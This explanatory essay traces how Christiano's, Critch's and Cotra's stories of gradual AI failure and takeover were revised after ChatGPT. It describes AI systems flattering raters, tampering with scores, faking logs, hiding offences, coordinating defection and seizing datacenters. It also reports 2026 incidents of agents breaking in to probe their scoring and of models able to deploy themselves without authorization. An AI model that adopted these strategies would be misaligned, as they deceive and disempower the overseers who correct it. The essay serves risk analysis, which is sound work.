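# How the authors and critics of gradual AI failure stories revised them after ChatGPT

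## The original stories, 2019 to 2021

Gradual AI failure stories are accounts of how people could lose control of their future to artificial intelligence through years of ordinary and mostly successful use. Earlier writing on AI risk tended to picture a single machine that rapidly improves itself and takes over the world within days. Between 2019 and 2021, two researchers, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, wrote stories in which companies, police forces and armies adopt AI because it works, come to depend on it, and find out too late that they cannot steer it. Christiano blamed a failure of alignment, the task of building AI systems that try to do what people want, while Critch put more weight on competition among firms and states, which he thought could lead to the same end whichever people or machines took part.

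Both men wrote before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so they were describing machines that nobody had yet built. Their critics also had no such machines to study, and argued mostly from economics, history and analogy.

Four terms recur throughout the debate. A *proxy failure* happens when a system optimizes a measurable stand-in for a goal and improving the stand-in no longer serves the goal. For example, a police force told to cut reported crime may start to discourage people from reporting it. *Human feedback training* means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. For instance, a rater compares two answers from a chatbot, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Christiano was the lead author of a 2017 paper on the method. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the score's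 designers did not intend. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting power-ups and never finished the race. A *language-model agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task, such as searching online shops, comparing prices and placing an order.

### Christiano's story of March 2019

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, tells his story in two parts, and the parts fail for different reasons.

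Part I begins with the claim that trial and error works only when results can be measured quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and use more of the ones that work, because votes are easy to count. A campaigner who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no such quick signal, so progress depends on understanding what one is doing and why it should help. Christiano lists other pairs like this, such as reported life satisfaction and a good life, or wealth on paper and real control over resources. People already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the difference because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for whatever improves the measure.

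In Christiano's story, people build proxies and for a while manage them well enough. Profit, for example, stands in for value to customers. When firms start to profit by manipulating customers, people notice, improve the measure and ban the abuse. Christiano expects this to work until the system grows too complex for human reasoning to patch. People then hand the patching over to machines as well, which they choose by trial and error against some other measurable target. Large attempts at reform eventually meet the combined resistance of millions of optimizers with simple goals.

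Paul Christiano does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his story, people do get richer for a time, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated observers disagree in good faith because the loss of control looks much like familiar corporate lobbying. In the end state, which he calls "going out with a whimper", human values are one force among many and not a strong one. In the comments he acknowledged that this slow stage might be short.

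Part II describes training a model as a search over policies (ways of choosing actions) that keeps the ones that score well. The search might find a policy that understands its situation and seeks influence for itself. This policy would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so the score cannot distinguish it from a policy that simply aims for what its trainers want.

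Christiano says he does not know how often influence-seeking would appear, and gives considerations on both sides. A wide range of goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes successful policies a little at a time, so a system might already be roughly right before it is capable enough to benefit from influence-seeking. But if it still understands the goal imperfectly at that point, a slight push towards influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slight improvement in its understanding. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear nearly always, even when developers try hard to prevent it.

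Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove. If overseers give more power to systems that seem friendly, seeming friendly becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Suppression depends on the overseer knowing something the system does not, and once systems outthink people, the overseers must be machines too, subject to the same pressure. Early on, influence-seeking systems do useful work. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, which may or may not alarm people enough to act. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail or defect at once. From then on the systems have less reason to behave. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster disturbs a few of them, their failures make the disturbance worse, and others follow. Christiano also gives a version without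 bloodshed, in which a general issues an order and nobody carries it out.

Christiano introduces the two parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", not as a forecast. In the comments, he gave as his median outcome that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a December 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he estimated that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure includes the chance that alignment succeeds. If people failed at alignment as badly as possible, he said, the loss would be close to total.

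Part I extends a pattern visible in institutions today. Part II argues about what can and cannot be inferred from a training score, and does not settle how common the dangerous policies are. Neither part rests on an experiment.

### Critch's production web

Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader and research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. It contains several stories in which humanity dies out, and in none of them is a single person or machine the cause. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist side by side.

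A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a social process that keeps its direction no matter which agents carry it out. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different moments, and the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend. Critch suspects AI risk works similarly, so aligning or shutting down one company's system might not change the outcome.

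His main illustration is the *production web*, a set of automated companies that trade with one another and can run without human workers or customers. It begins when software companies sell an assistant that reads a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, and firms that refuse it fall behind. Companies close to full automation in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly among themselves, because that closes deals faster. Within a few years they have replaced their human staff, on very generous retirement terms. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods become so cheap that nobody can make a legal case for harm, since American antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare. By the time people agree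 that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run down.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax their rules or lose significance. In a much faster version, the world goes from a new digital currency to self-copying factories in a little over a year. He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries deter each other with automatic retaliation and a faulty detector sets it off. Having human officers decide whether to retaliate doesn't help if they rely on the same detector.

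Competitive pressure stays constant. Critch describes it as a control loop that rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including human beings. A reader can explain such a disaster by the conduct of many agents, each partly responsible, or by the pressure that shaped them all. Critch thinks both explanations are true and that each suggests its own remedy. The first suggests better preferences in every agent, and the second suggests weaker competition and more cooperative institutions. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He also credits earlier versions of the idea, including the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of companies that run without people.

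The retellings make the concept clear, but they are weak evidence for it, since Critch wrote all of them and chose where they end. Christiano objected in the comments that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the same trade and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. He asked where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Critch's companies do not settle the question because they are misaligned from the start, with objectives that consist of large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. The main disagreement between Critch and Christiano remained whether competition alone would be enough to push people out if the systems did what their owners wanted.

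### Christiano's second story, April 2021

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano posted "Another (outer) alignment failure story", which he had written some months before. Outer alignment concerns whether a system's training objective matches what people want. Inner alignment, the subject of Part II of the 2019 story, concerns whether the system pursues that objective or some other goal. Christiano warned that he had made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, each to about the 10th or 20th percentile of what he thought likely.

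The story begins with a pleasant economic boom, in which machine learning runs factories and shipping, designs robots and advises investors. Soon people cannot evaluate a factory plan or an investment argument themselves, so they judge by results, such as whether the account balance goes up or the simulated city survives the war game. Some results turn out to be fake. A machine learning adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. Drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine.

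People fix each of these failures. They penalize the adviser when the fraud comes to light, retrain on corrected audits, and add satellites and other sensors that are hard to fool together. The fixes work, and the systems learn to avoid anything that would look wrong next year. But machines increasingly build and maintain the sensors, the audits and the law enforcement, and their goal is that nobody ever reports a problem. Some people want to stop, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Automated watchdogs still raise alarms, but people can no longer tell which ones are real. In the end, machines destroy or corrupt the sensors, seize the datacenters, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and no report shows that the system for detecting problems has broken down.

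The 2019 story had two dangers, the proxies and the influence-seeking policies that happened to survive training. In the later story, the proxies alone lead to catastrophe. Every system learns more or less what its trainers rewarded, which is to make things look good to well-informed human judges, and the story still ends in violent dispossession. In the comments of 2019, Christiano had written that only an inner failure should make people worry about an AI killing everyone. Correction, which took up a few sentences in 2019, is now most of the plot, and it succeeds many times before it fails. No outside shock sets off the collapse. Christiano also puts about three years between a somewhat strange world and the end, and says that more time would make the story significantly less frightening.

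Christiano did not think this was the most likely route. He called the assumption that all the systems generalize so neatly from their training one of the least realistic parts of the story, and he sketched a variant in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power for some other goal. Critch objected to the term "outer alignment" because he thought it encouraged a mistaken belief that technical solutions to alignment would be enough. Christiano answered that every machine in his story was misaligned, and that none of them was trying to help people but failing because of how the machines interacted.

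### Early objections

Robin Hanson, an economist who had long argued against Yudkowsky's sudden takeover, answered Christiano's 2019 story within the year. His reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treats the story as a case of the principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) hires an agent whose knowledge and actions they cannot fully see. Such agents can earn "agency rents", a surplus above what their work costs them, and the principal gets somewhat less than they wanted. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity, so if AI doubles what people get done, it may double what they lose to their agents, but they still come out ahead. Christiano's story requires the losses to outgrow the gains until people are worse off than before. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that, and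 noted that its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He asks readers to picture a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer ones.

A commenter under *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) pointed out that Hanson had asked whether AI agents are dangerous on average, when the worry is that at least one powerful system turns dangerous. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the economics in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that economists had studied situations very different from those in the AI stories, so their findings do not transfer easily. Hanson's own list of what makes agents troublesome also supports Christiano somewhat, because it includes hidden information, hidden actions and agents that coordinate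 easily, all of which Part II assumes to an extreme degree. Still, Hanson was right that nobody had shown the losses would grow in the way the story needs. Years later a reader posted under Hanson's reply a July 2023 experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task. The experiment shows that the conflict occurs, but not how the losses grow.

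Others asked what AI adds to problems that institutions already have. One commenter observed in 2019 that companies and governments already chase easy measures and usually keep the damage within bounds. Christiano answered that machine learning at the time consisted largely of trying things and doing more of what works. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, took up the question at length in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that web search has left people better informed even though it optimizes simple measures. Societies also tend to stop uses that do serious damage, and finance and health care are already heavily regulated against much smaller risks. Ngo further argued that an AI would need reasoning about as general as a person's to suppress complaints across a whole country despite creative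 human opposition. But a system that general could also learn a vague goal from instructions, so he questioned why it would keep pursuing a crude measure.

Christiano replied that he had never meant the systems to be narrow. They may understand perfectly well what they are doing, but people select them by trial and error and can select only for what they can check. He and Ngo then discussed whether a capable model learns from training to follow instructions or to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Ngo distinguished the measures developers use in training, which take few resources, from the more demanding ones they use afterwards to see whether a system is doing a good job. He argued that a system would not learn to game measures on which it had never trained. Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of measure to be small. He thought it quite realistic to train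 on ten thousand historical examples of year-long plans, but saw about an even chance that results over such long periods would take too many resources to train on. Ngo came away much more sympathetic to Christiano's view. He added a note to his post saying that he no longer fully endorsed its section on the slow catastrophe, which had misread Christiano's intention. He remained fairly optimistic that models would learn to do what people say.

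A commenter on Part II argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another. By analogy, the world might not recover if every head of government launched a coup on the same day, but nobody expects that to happen because leaders have no way to coordinate it. Another commenter answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders turned on the state without any strong mechanism for acting together. A later reader complained that the account of correlated failure was too vague to test because it does not say what the failing systems do or which shocks society could survive. This seems to me the weakest part of the 2019 story.

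### Six premises to check

Taken together, the stories depend on six claims that evidence could support or undermine.

1. Systems that optimize a measurable stand-in find ways to score well that their designers did not intend, and the gap between score and goal widens as the systems become more capable.
2. Developers and firms select AI systems by their measured results over longer and longer tasks, because systems chosen this way outperform systems whose steps people understand and approve.
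3. Training sometimes produces influence-seeking systems, and their scores do not distinguish them from systems that do what people want.
4. People notice and repair the early failures, but the repairs come to depend on AI systems whose work people cannot check, and later harm goes unrecognized until it is too late to reverse.
5. Many systems would fail together in response to one shock, at a time when society relies on them too heavily to recover.
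6. Competition pushes firms and states to automate until the economy can run without people, whoever moves first, and aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent this. Critch holds this premise; Christiano disputes its last part.

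## Cotra's 2022 story of a model trained on human feedback

Christiano's 2019 account left open how often training would produce a system that seeks influence. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed that question for one training method, the most straightforward one she could imagine working. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) argued that this method would more likely than not lead to an AI takeover if developers took only obvious precautions. By a takeover she means that AI systems gain control and make sure that people cannot take it back. She wrote that Christiano had influenced her views on alignment the most, and credited another researcher, Carl Shulman, with introducing her to many of the key arguments.

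### One company, one model

Cotra tells the argument as the story of a fictional company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Alex solves maths problems, plays games, writes software and gives business advice. People rate much of this work, sometimes relying on an automatic measure such as the score in a game. Cotra calls this recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks". It combined techniques already in use, so a team with enough computing power and money for raters could have started on it at once.

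Her conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, and do not stop before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that the recipe keeps working at larger scale until it yields a model that can advance science by itself. The third is that companies work hard on everyday misbehaviour but take only basic steps against a takeover. Cotra found the second assumption plausible enough to examine closely. She said repeatedly that she adopted the other two to see what would happen without special effort. Her judgment of "more likely than not" therefore applies to a more reckless world than the one she expected. In the comments she put her probability of doom from AI at "something like 25%".

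### From good scores to a takeover

The story depends on what Alex knows about itself. Alex works with raters constantly, does machine learning research and can read papers about systems like itself, and Magma has good reason to teach it that it is a model whose job is to help. Cotra expects Alex to learn in detail how its rewards are determined, and she calls this understanding situational awareness. She compares Alex to an English major who knows how the professor's politics affect the grading.

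Such a model can notice when honesty would earn it less reward. Raters hold some false beliefs, so a true answer sometimes scores lower than the one they expect. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by keeping quiet. In most cases, which are milder, Alex could flatter its raters, or improve the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain, which people watch, while neglecting its resilience to a rare shortage, which they don't. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly goes against the raters' intent whenever that earns more reward. Even a few such opportunities give this strategy a higher score than honesty. If Magma removed all of them, the two strategies would score the same.

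Magma's researchers look for bad behaviour, add training examples that punish it, and test Alex on cases it has not seen. Cotra expects this to work for everything the researchers can test, including prejudiced speech and the accidental deletion of a codebase. But each patch only changes which behaviour is rewarded. If Magma hires better-informed raters, Alex learns to please the best-informed raters Magma could plausibly employ. If Magma stages fake chances to cheat, Alex learns to estimate whether a chance is real. For example, if recognizing a security hole takes knowledge that no engineer has, the hole is probably not a trap. If researchers go back and punish past offences, Alex learns to avoid the offences that someone might later uncover.

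Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex into the world, where they design better chips, earn money and improve their own software. Engineers can no longer judge particular decisions, so they reward broad results, such as rising profits. Alex scores best by giving people most of what they want until its copies could hold off any attempt to correct them. After that, it could score higher by taking control of the rewards. People can never give the maximum every time, because training needs room to reward improvement and people make mistakes, but Alex could set the rewards as high as it liked. Depending on its exact goals, it could edit the records in a datacenter, coerce the people who enter the scores, or feed them false reports.

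Cotra thinks it very plausible that Alex would care about something other than reward, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and left them with desires for companionship and prestige. She expects a takeover then too, because a population with its own aims would do better without people trying to retrain it. She grants that Alex might want to help, but argues that a helpful Alex would have had to play the training game just as ruthlessly, so its rewards would not be a reason to expect helpfulness over some other motive. When a commenter asked why such a system would harm anyone, she replied that she was not at all confident it would kill everyone, but that she expected some violence, perhaps on the scale of past conquests by better-armed peoples.

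### What she took from 2019 and what she replaced

Cotra keeps the central problem of Christiano's Part II, that a dangerous system would also behave well in training. She also keeps his claim that overseers who punish suspicious behaviour end up favouring systems that hide it. As in his story, the turning point comes when people can no longer correct the systems and the systems no longer have a reason to behave well.

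Christiano described a search over many policies that might or might not find an influence-seeking one, which would score as well as the good policy. In Cotra's story the good policy scores worse because Magma's own rewards push Alex away from honesty, so the danger doesn't depend on the search happening to find a stray goal. Her claim is stronger than Christiano's, and part of it is easier to check, because researchers can test whether raters reward false or flattering answers. Cotra notes that the training game is closely related to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal, which it would pursue when it could. Her idea is somewhat broader, since a model may also play the training game simply to get the reward.

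She also replaces the many systems in Christiano's economy with copies of one developer's model. His critics had asked how systems with separate owners would come to defect together. Copies of one model share whatever motives training gave them, which removes much of that difficulty. The change also removes most of the gradualness, because the copies advance technology so fast that Cotra likens Magma's engineers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. She did not expect events to go like this. She thought it plausible that AI able to transform the world would arrive in the coming 15 to 30 years, with a more than 5% chance of its arriving within ten, and expected many specialized models to learn on the job over a long period. She chose the single fast model because it made the argument easier to explain, and believed the argument would also apply to the slower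 case. The slow decline of Christiano's Part I survives mainly after release, when people who no longer understand the models' work reward it using crude measures.

### The recipe and ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same order as Magma in Cotra's story, starting with prediction, then imitation of human examples, then human ratings. She had assembled this sequence from existing methods, correctly expecting that companies would keep using them. Other details also held up. She expected developers to teach a model that it is an AI assistant, and expected ordinary safety training to make models fit for sale without settling whether they would take over. Alex works from images of a screen, types on a keyboard and writes notes to itself, which is close to how some later language-model agents operate. She included automatic rewards but focused on human ratings, so she wrote less about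 the checkable results that developers later used to train reasoning models.

Cotra seems to have underrated pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. She treated this stage mostly as a source of knowledge. Alex may already understand reward from reading about reinforcement learning, and so might start maximizing it "nearly immediately". She therefore rejected the comparison with a child who learns early not to steal and still won't steal as an adult. But human text also contains manners, moral talk and many examples of decent conduct, and ChatGPT learned from all of this before any rater scored an answer. A model that begins with such habits could still lose them if dishonesty were rewarded often enough, and Cotra doubted that an aversion to tricks would survive "consistent and significant rewards for deception". The disagreement then depends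 on how much reinforcement learning follows pretraining and how often it rewards deceit, and nobody could determine either from ChatGPT.

The public also began using ChatGPT long before it could do a scientist's work, so people saw its misbehaviour early. Cotra's simplified story cleanly separates the laboratory from the outside world. In the same post, however, she said she expected companies to train their models continuously through use, which turned out closer to the truth.

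### Scoring well and controlling the score

The weakest step in the argument is from earning good scores to seizing control of the scoring. Raters' mistakes explain why training would favour flattery, but they do not show that a model would come to pursue reward itself, or plan for months to get it.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the main objection in the comments on Cotra's post. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, which does not imply that the model values reward, and he asked why reward would become the aim that governs its behaviour. Cotra answered that she had no settled view on whether it would. Her claim was about behaviour. She argued that many possible minds could play the training game and that training would filter out those that did not, because a model able to work out which actions earn the most reward would face pressure to use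 that ability. Turner replied that some neuroscientists know that stimulating the right part of their own brains would be intensely rewarding, yet they do not do it. He also doubted that designers would throw away an impressive system for missing some reward. Cotra replied that she meant filtering by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model after each example, not by the designers' choice.

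Her reply defends the claim about training, but the takeover still depends on her other argument, that independence would serve almost any motive better. That holds for a model with a stake in the distant future, but a model that cares only about finishing its current task gains little from a coup. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, made a related point, arguing that a company in a hurry would train on near-term results and so produce a model more short-sighted than its managers. Cotra answered that developers would naturally keep correcting rewards as they learned how things had turned out, and that a model trained this way would come to care about its final recorded reward, however late it was set. Shulman added that such a model might even fear a takeover it played no part in, because the victorious AIs could lower its past rewards as punishment. Much therefore depends on whether developers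 revise rewards long after the fact. Another reader asked why Alex would not settle for controlling its datacenter, which seemed easier than controlling humanity. Part of the answer, from Cotra's post, is that people would try to take the datacenter back.

She also said she would change her mind if researchers, many times and in different domains, showed that a model had some ability, rewarded it for using that ability, and correctly predicted that it would do some other particular thing instead. She did not think she could learn much from experiments on the models of 2022, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game.

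By 2026 people were arguing about this using evidence from actual models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described a broad tendency in models to *appear* successful. He speculated that much of it came from a mix of motives that had done well in training. In the discussion that followed, he said that Anthropic's models probably did not play the training game even moderately well, though he was unsure, and that some of OpenAI's models, perhaps older ones, did. This supports Cotra's claim about what training favours more than it supports the idea of a model that wants reward for its own sake.

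### What Cotra has said since

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, restated her case for general readers in the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, and kept her condition that nobody takes specific countermeasures. Cotra later turned to the countermeasures. In an interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, she discussed the AI companies' plan to use AI labour to make AI safe. In 2022 she had mentioned help from other models only as a possibility, and thought there might be little time to make it work. She also said in the interview that there was a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

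By then she had joined METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. She and her colleague Hjalmar Wijk led a 2026 study of four leading AI companies. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, the study concluded that models at all four now had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized deployments of themselves.

On 26 August 2026 METR published an investigation by Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three had spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they found that the agents broke in to learn about a check on their scores that OpenAI never ran. Writing in a personal capacity that week, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot. She wrote that it felt more than 50% of the way from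 the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full takeover that would begin with control of the AI company. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside a company within another six months, and she was not sure people would get another warning this clear before it was too late. She gave no new figure for the overall probability of doom.

Those agents tried to tamper with their own scoring, a behaviour Turner had doubted training would produce. But Cotra also reported that some of them gave up their own runs to help the group, which a model that wanted only its own reward would not do. Where the danger arises has also changed. In 2022 she thought it plausible that Alex would escape during training, but she set that possibility aside and had Magma release it first.

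In a later post, Cotra observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a run of such incidents. Her 2022 story assumed that companies would race without pausing and take only basic precautions, and Magma never slows down. OpenAI and Anthropic had departed from both assumptions, though their agents had already broken out by then.

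## Christiano's mechanism and probabilities after ChatGPT

Paul Christiano restated his account on 26 February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, in a talk at an alignment workshop. The research organization FAR.AI published the transcript. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), he described the route to catastrophe that he considered most likely, though not the only one. He used "takeover" to mean the total disempowerment of humanity.

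### A world that runs on AI

In the 2019 story, society becomes dependent on AI as events unfold, whereas in the talk it is already dependent before anything goes badly wrong. AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most trades and would fight any war. Where people still take part, they need AI to tell them what is going on. Christiano did not say when this might happen, but he pointed out that if the economic effect of AI doubled every year, it would not take long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions.

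One listener asked why it should matter that people can't follow the machines' work. Christiano agreed that people already live with systems they don't understand. If someone showed him an Amazon warehouse, he said, he could explain little more than that it somehow delivers things, and he trusts that somebody made the decisions for a reason. In the future his talk describes, AI systems usually make those decisions, and perhaps no human knows what is going on. People would come to see the economy much as they see an organism, which recovers from an injury in ways they can't explain.

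Christiano drew two consequences from this. First, people who cannot judge a decision can still judge how it turned out, so they rely more on *outcome-based training*, reinforcement learning that rewards an action's measured result rather than the steps that led to it. He compared this to selecting an organism by how well it does, regardless of how it makes decisions. Second, people stop catching misbehaviour themselves, and AI systems monitor other AI systems, enforce the law and defend against attack because events move too fast for humans.

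Christiano did not think a world in which AI systems acting together could overpower humanity was bad in itself. In the futures he hoped for, people would also reach that point, but they would wait until they were confident that the systems would not try. He thought people would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system in existence in early 2023 had turned on them at once.

### Two routes from training to takeover

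One route to AI takeover is reward hacking. Outcome-based training may produce a system that considers many possible actions and picks the one that leads to the highest reward. Such a system has a reason to take over if corrupting the measurements is the best way to get a high reward.

Christiano described a range of ways AI systems could corrupt the evaluation of their work, each defeating a more thorough check than the one before. At the mild end, a system flatters its raters. A system that writes code might predict which tests a reviewer will run and write something that makes them misbehave. It might create false logs to make its code seem to have worked after release. It might replace the software engineers use to log in to a server, so that nobody investigating remotely can find out what happened. At the far end, AI systems together disempower humanity, and no one can go back and lower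 the score. He credited Cotra for the idea that reward is ultimately a set of entries in a training record, which was central to her 2022 story.

Christiano doubted that people would see AI systems progress steadily from small offences to complete takeover. For a system that cares about its final score, any offence that people later detect and punish is a mistake, so only a complete takeover would benefit it. He left open whether punishing smaller offences would teach systems to be honest or to hide their offences better.

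In the other route, deceptive alignment, the system has a hidden goal, which might be its own survival or the number of paper clips in the world, and it scores well so that training will not change it. This resembles the influence-seeking policy in Part II of the 2019 story. The reward-hacking route comes from Part I, but in the talk the crude measures also give the machines a motive to seize control.

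Christiano called both routes plausible and thought that together they made the danger more likely than either would alone. He put outcomes like these at "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely". He had spent a long time on possible remedies and said that none seemed great but many might work. If the problems were real, he expected clear experimental evidence in advance, with a very good chance of convincing demonstrations in a laboratory and some crazy behaviour outside it. He would be surprised if the warning signs included AI systems taking over a whole country. He did not think that even a language model threatening to kill a rater's family over a bad rating would persuade people to stop.

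### Why many systems might defect together

Readers had found the correlated failure described in the 2019 story vague, and one had objected that influential systems would police each other. In 2023 Christiano answered more fully, drawing on coups and revolts.

Christiano began by granting that a single misbehaving system is generally not a problem, because other AI systems would oppose it or alert people. As long as takeover is impossible, attempting it is a losing strategy, so even systems that would like to defect behave well. Once the systems could succeed by acting jointly, the same systems with the same motives could be in either of two stable situations, depending on what each expects of the others. If each expects the others to stay loyal and crush a rebel, it stays loyal too. If each expects the others to rebel, nothing deters it from joining them.

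Christiano used no mathematics, but the choice can be written as an inequality. Suppose that, compared with staying loyal, a system gains *G* by joining a takeover that succeeds and loses *L* by joining one that fails. If *p* is the probability it assigns to success, it does better to join when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). Anything that raises *p* or lowers *L* for many systems at once can shift them from staying loyal to joining.

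He gave several examples. A war makes it harder for people to notice and respond to strange behaviour, which also makes defecting safer. A few systems might start misbehaving because they think a takeover will probably work. As the world grows stranger, others conclude that people are losing control and seize some of that control themselves. Systems might also tell each other that it is time to defect, as human conspirators do. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defectors it takes to convince the rest, so human control becomes less stable as the systems become more capable.

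This improves on the 2019 version by explaining how systems with no prior agreement could turn against humans at nearly the same time. But the systems must share a flaw, because if only some of the most capable ones would welcome a takeover, the others remain a deterrent. They must also be willing to wait. When asked whether AI might first take over a single country, Christiano said it depended on what goals training had produced. A system that wants only to control its own computer for thirty seconds would defect early and on a small scale, and he thought such local failures could be a great source of evidence.

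### Part I as a form of power-seeking

Christiano had already stated the connection between poor measures and AI seizing power more directly in a comment thread on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. Beneath a survey of AI threat models, a commenter questioned whether "you get what you measure", Christiano's title for Part I, was a separate danger. The commenter argued that dependence on AI does no lasting harm while people can still find and fix its faults, as YouTube did when it changed a recommendation system that maximized clicks. Other people had given reasons why the damage might become permanent, including short-term incentives, companies' influence over regulators and honest disagreement about whether anything was wrong. To the commenter, each seemed either too weak to cause an existential catastrophe or dependent on AI that seeks power.

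Christiano agreed. He considered the catastrophic versions of Part I a subset of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". Poor measurement might also prevent AI from helping with problems that give no quick feedback, such as how to govern better. He considered that a missed opportunity, like the failures of an education system, rather than an existential risk in itself.

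The survey came out at the end of 2021 and his reply probably followed within months, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have prompted it. His second story, from April 2021, already ended with machines seizing datacenters, and even in 2019 the optimizers in Part I resisted reform. But his remark means that a machine gaming its measure is no longer evidence by itself for the catastrophic version of Part I. Someone also has to show that such machines would stop people from correcting them.

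### The probabilities of April 2023

On 27 April 2023 Christiano posted a list of probabilities on the forum LessWrong. People often asked him for the chance of a really bad outcome from AI, and he wanted to answer several versions of the question in one place. He separated dying from having a bad future, since AI might take over without killing everyone. A reader collected the figures, with diagrams of how they fit together, in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. In Christiano's list, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

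| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that people build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% additional deaths; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

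More than half of the 46% comes from outcomes other than takeover. Christiano had told AXRP in 2021 that he thought mostly about alignment but that AI could go badly in other ways, and here he estimated how likely those were. The list has no separate entry for the slow decline of Part I, which fits his view that the catastrophic versions of that decline are takeovers.

By his estimates, about half of AI takeovers would kill most people. This is approximate, because the 11% has a ten-year limit and the 22% does not, but he told a reader who asked that almost all the takeover risk fell within those ten years. He expected people to survive a takeover mainly if the AI systems cared about them at least a little.

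Christiano did not recommend deferring to his 15% estimate, the only one that had much to do with his daily work, and "definitely" did not recommend deferring to the others. He said he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. He asked people to treat the figures as having 0.5 significant figures, meaning that even the first digit is doubtful.

In the comments, a reader estimated that takeover or extinction was at least 95% likely if governments and companies failed to respond effectively. Christiano estimated that if nobody tried to prevent it, the chance of human-built systems taking over would be about 50% rather than 15%. If nobody ever tried, he thought eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely. He also doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning, since firms want products that work and some of their employees worry about the risk. He said he had very little idea how real the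 problem would turn out to be, which depended on open questions such as whether deceptive alignment occurs and whether models that learn to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly.

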